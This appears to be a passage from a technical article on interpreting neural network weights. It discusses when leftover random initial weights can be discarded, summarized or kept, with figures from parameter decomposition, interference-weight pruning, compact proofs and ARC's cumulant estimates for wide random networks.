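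Language is harder, because the weights determine the output for every possible sequence but don't show which sequences people write. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give an example from a one-layer Transformer with 2.9 million parameters. On the direct path from the current token to the next, the largest weight from "IN" favours "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, and other parts of the network usually outweigh its effect. Someone who read only the largest weights would report a rule that makes the predictions slightly worse whenever it has any effect, and would need some knowledge of the text to recognize the mistake.

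### What a parameter decomposition leaves over

One way to read all the weights is to split each matrix into simple pieces and see what remains. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this at the interpretability company Goodfire for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its feedforward layers have 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the same dimensions as the example layer in the earlier calculations. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each matrix as

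W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece u_c v_cᵀ responds to one input direction, v_c, and writes along one output direction, u_c. Training makes the pieces reproduce the network's output while keeping the number needed on any one token as small as possible. The leftover component Δ is whatever the pieces fail to capture, which training keeps small and the method treats as unneeded by definition. The decomposition covers 24 matrices with 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ever matter, and about 205 matter on a typical token.

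Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. They also converted each loss into the fraction of the original pretraining compute that the network had used when it first reached that loss.

| What remains in the network | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
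| Pieces shrunk at random where unneeded, without Δ | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only the pieces needed at each position, without Δ | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Dropping Δ raises the loss by 0.01 nats, which makes the perplexity about 1% higher. The last 18% of pretraining lowered the loss by only that much, because the loss was falling very slowly by then. A reader can probably ignore this difference when explaining how the network closes brackets, but cannot ignore it when claiming to have explained everything the network learned.

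In a harsher test, an optimizer chooses how far to shrink each unneeded part to maximize the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and the altered network's, which is zero when both assign the same probabilities.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
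| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered network is much worse than uniform guessing. If parts of a network cancel each other's output, removing only some of them can do harm even when removing them all together does not. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness to such attacks is necessarily desirable. The figures also don't show how much of the damage involves Δ.

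Δ is not the same as the random residue, because the method fits the pieces to W as a whole and never uses the initial weights W₀. The pieces can therefore include surviving initial weights, and Δ can include learned weights that the pieces missed. The rise of 0.01 nats shows that Δ is nearly expendable on this text, but it does not show what removing cW₀ would do. Anyone with the initial checkpoint could check how Δ and the random residue overlap by projecting both Δ and the sum of the pieces onto W₀.

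Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, agree with Zhong and Andreas that interpreting weights requires data. They argue that a matrix can be split in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which split matches the mechanisms the network uses. Their method links each piece to a feature of the network's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output. On one matrix from the language model Gemma-2-2B, a judging model had to identify an example that didn't belong to a piece. It succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, the rate for guessing, with pieces from adversarial parameter decomposition. The comparison suggests that a training signal close to the matrix helps in larger models. Both methods learn from text, so it doesn't test whether the weights can be read without data.

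### Interference weights

Turner and colleagues looked for a different kind of expendable weight. When a network stores features in superposition, connecting two of them also creates unintended connections between others. The paper calls a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the network's predictions.

These connections are inner products of vectors, not entries of a weight matrix. For example, a token's embedding and a possible next token's unembedding are both vectors with 256 entries, and their inner product gives the current token's direct effect on the next token's score. Turner and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight. Writing out the virtual weights between all tokens, positions, features and outputs expands the 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million numbers.

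For every virtual weight they estimated its effectiveness, the amount by which it changes the output probabilities. They then removed the least effective ones.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest virtual weights did much more damage than removing the least effective ones, because helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights lowered the loss on average, though the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing 70% still leaves about 99 million virtual weights, 34 times the network's number of parameters. With only 1% left, which is close to the number of parameters, the network performed much worse. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is not enough to make the network readable in terms of these features,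 and that a better set of features may be necessary.

Interference weights come from squeezing features into too few dimensions, so they would remain even if training erased every trace of W₀. They can still look like leftover random weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights matched across two networks with different random seeds, but the interference weights were independent, as noise inherited from W₀ would also be.

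Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so any random residue in the embedding and unembedding vectors adds a small random term to every virtual weight between them. Pruning virtual weights doesn't remove this residue from the matrices, because each matrix entry contributes to thousands of virtual weights. If pruning does little harm to the network, that is therefore no evidence about how much harm deleting cW₀ would do.

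Olah and colleagues suggest that readers may need to be able to ignore interference weights to read whole networks. They think these weights probably matter less than others for alignment, but they call their note preliminary and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

### Proofs have to allow for the worst

A reader who wants a guarantee cannot drop part of a network just because it did no harm in tests. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied what happens to unexplained weights in a formal proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer Transformers without feedforward layers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

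Each proof combines a general theorem with a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. Shorter programs rely on an interpretation of the weights, that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. They assume that everything the interpretation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most.

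| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's paths and check cases with three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation to check fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the direct path, with a careful bound on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a crude bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

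The direct path from the last number to the output hardly affects the real networks, but the proof in the last row allows for so much error in this path that it guarantees almost nothing. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when the interpretation was closer to the actual weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade an explanation of a network, and lists later work that uses them, including a 2025 paper by Jaburi and colleagues.

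The errors grow fastest when several matrices act in sequence. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, the product of matrices that sets the attention responds almost entirely to one direction, about 620 times more strongly than to the next. Simplifying that product causes little error. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee trivial.

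Multiplying the maximum stretch of each matrix can greatly overestimate how much the matrices stretch a vector together. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with independent Gaussian entries, scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector, can stretch some vector by a factor of about 2. For ten such independent matrices, a proof that uses only these factors must allow for a total stretch of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But the direction that one matrix stretches most is unrelated to the direction that the next stretches most, so together they stretch no vector by more than about 5.3 and leave the length of a typical vector unchanged. Proving this for ten particular matrices requires a calculation with their entries.

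Gross and colleagues suspect that the reason random errors don't build up in a network often has no short, readable explanation. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, though the conclusions would no longer be certain.

### Estimates for wide random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies such arguments, has worked out one for networks whose weights are all random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take a network with several hidden layers, each of width n, and ask for its average output on Gaussian inputs. The obvious method is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. Theirs doesn't run the network at all. It tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the means and covariances of the neurons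 and continues with measures of how far their joint distribution departs from a Gaussian:

1. It starts from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weight matrix, it uses the actual weights to convert the cumulants of the layer's inputs into those of its weighted sums.
3. At each activation function, it approximates the new cumulants with a series of polynomials and keeps those up to a chosen order K.
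4. After the last layer, it reports the mean.

In a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, the average output depends on the particular random weights only through a few sums. If we know only that the entries of both weight matrices have variance 2/n, the best guess for the average output is zero, and the mean squared error is about 0.64. Each hidden neuron has an average output close to 0.564, so multiplying 0.564 by the sum of an output neuron's weights reduces the error to about 0.0012. Sampling would need about 1,100 inputs to do as well. Also using the exact length of each hidden neuron's weight vector removes the remaining error.

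For deeper networks, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth, polynomial activations and a small enough target error, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of order n. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, it needed about a thousandth as many operations as sampling when there were two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth as many when there were four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, it did worse than sampling. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the current code is also often slower than sampling in actual running time.

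The method is most useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. For probabilities near one in 570,000, their typical error was below 30% of the probability, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than always answering zero.

All of this depends on the weights being random. In a wide random network of width n, two neurons typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.06 at width 256. The formula for the activation step contains powers of this correlation, which quickly become negligible. The square is 0.004 and the cube is 0.0002. If training raises the correlation between two neurons to 0.9, the square is 0.81 and the cube is 0.73, so the terms that the method drops may matter.

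The difficulty appears even when training adjusts only the output weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers a network with a random first layer, trained output weights and a final activation function, which is a random-feature model apart from the final activation. ARC does not expect tracking cumulants to work there, because output weights chosen to suit the random neurons can make high-order cumulants large. For example, the trained output weights might produce (x₁² − 1)/√2, which has mean 0 and variance 1 but exceeds 3 on about 2.2% of Gaussian inputs, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. ARC's proposed method for this case takes the coefficients of the learned polynomial as an extra input.

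For fully trained networks, ARC hopes to supply similar "advice" about which departures from a Gaussian to track, updated at every training step. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. This resembles the split between learned weights and random residue, but the estimate would need the random part to behave like a fresh sample once the structure is known, and a residue that other weights have adapted to doesn't. ARC has not yet carried out this programme, and it says that one version, in which the advice is a compressed description of the weights, probably doesn't work as stated.

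### Discarding, summarizing or keeping the residue

Which of these treatments to use for a particular network depends on what the reader wants to claim about it, for which inputs, and with how much error. Most of the evidence then comes from zeroing the residue cW₀ and from redrawing it.

| Evidence on the inputs in question | Treatment of the residue | What the description of the network must include |
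|---|---|---|
| Zeroing changes the output by less than the permitted error | Discard it | Only the other weights |
| Zeroing does too much damage, but several fresh draws do not | Replace it with its statistics | The distribution of the random weights and their independence from the others |
| Fresh draws do too much damage | Keep the exact values | The numbers themselves |

If setting the leftover random weights to zero does no harm but replacing them with new random values does, the reader may still discard them, but may not describe the network as its learned weights plus arbitrary noise.

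Testing whether the residue can be discarded throughout a network requires zeroing it in every layer at once, because small errors can add up and opposing effects can cancel. Average loss is also a poor guide to rare events. If removing the residue raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 100,000, that raises the average by only 0.00005 nats. A claim that the network never does something dangerous needs a test on the inputs where it might, or a bound that covers them.

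Replacing the leftover random weights with their statistics is appropriate in cases like the neurons that share one learned direction and have equal readout weights. The statistics describe only the neurons' combined output, so a claim about what one of them does must still be based on that neuron's own weights.

Exact values can be necessary even when they have no meaning. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends on only ten of them. The output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits, purely by chance. We can identify which ten bits matter, but the 49% has no further explanation, and finding it means checking the settings. In the same way, a readout may rely on the particular random numbers in W₀ only because they were there when training began. If a pseudorandom generator produced those numbers, its code and seed are a very short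 description of them, which lets someone rebuild the network but doesn't make it any easier to understand.

In an invented example, a reader wants to describe one feedforward matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons. The language model it belongs to has a loss of 3.000 on ordinary prose, and the reader will accept an increase of 0.005 in that loss. The initial checkpoint is available, and projection gives c = 0.22, so the residue is 0.22W₀. On the layer's real inputs, the residue produces outputs about a fifth as large as those of the whole matrix.

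Zeroing the residue raises the loss to 3.060, so the reader can't discard it. Ten partial redraws, each as large a change as zeroing, give losses between 3.050 and 3.070. Random weights of the right size are therefore not enough, and other weights must have adapted to these particular values. Those weights may use the residue's output or merely cancel it, but either way the description must include the residue's exact values.

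Forty principal directions account for most of the variance of the layer's inputs. Keeping the residue's response to those 40 directions and zeroing its response to the other 728 gives a loss of 3.003, which is within the limit. The reader can therefore keep only 3,072 × 40 = 122,880 numbers for the residue, about 5% of the matrix's 2.4 million.

On computer code, the layer's inputs vary along different directions than on prose. The full network's loss on code is 2.500, and using the shortened description raises it to 2.580. The reader may use the shortened description for prose, but for code the reader has to restore the whole residue and search for the directions again.
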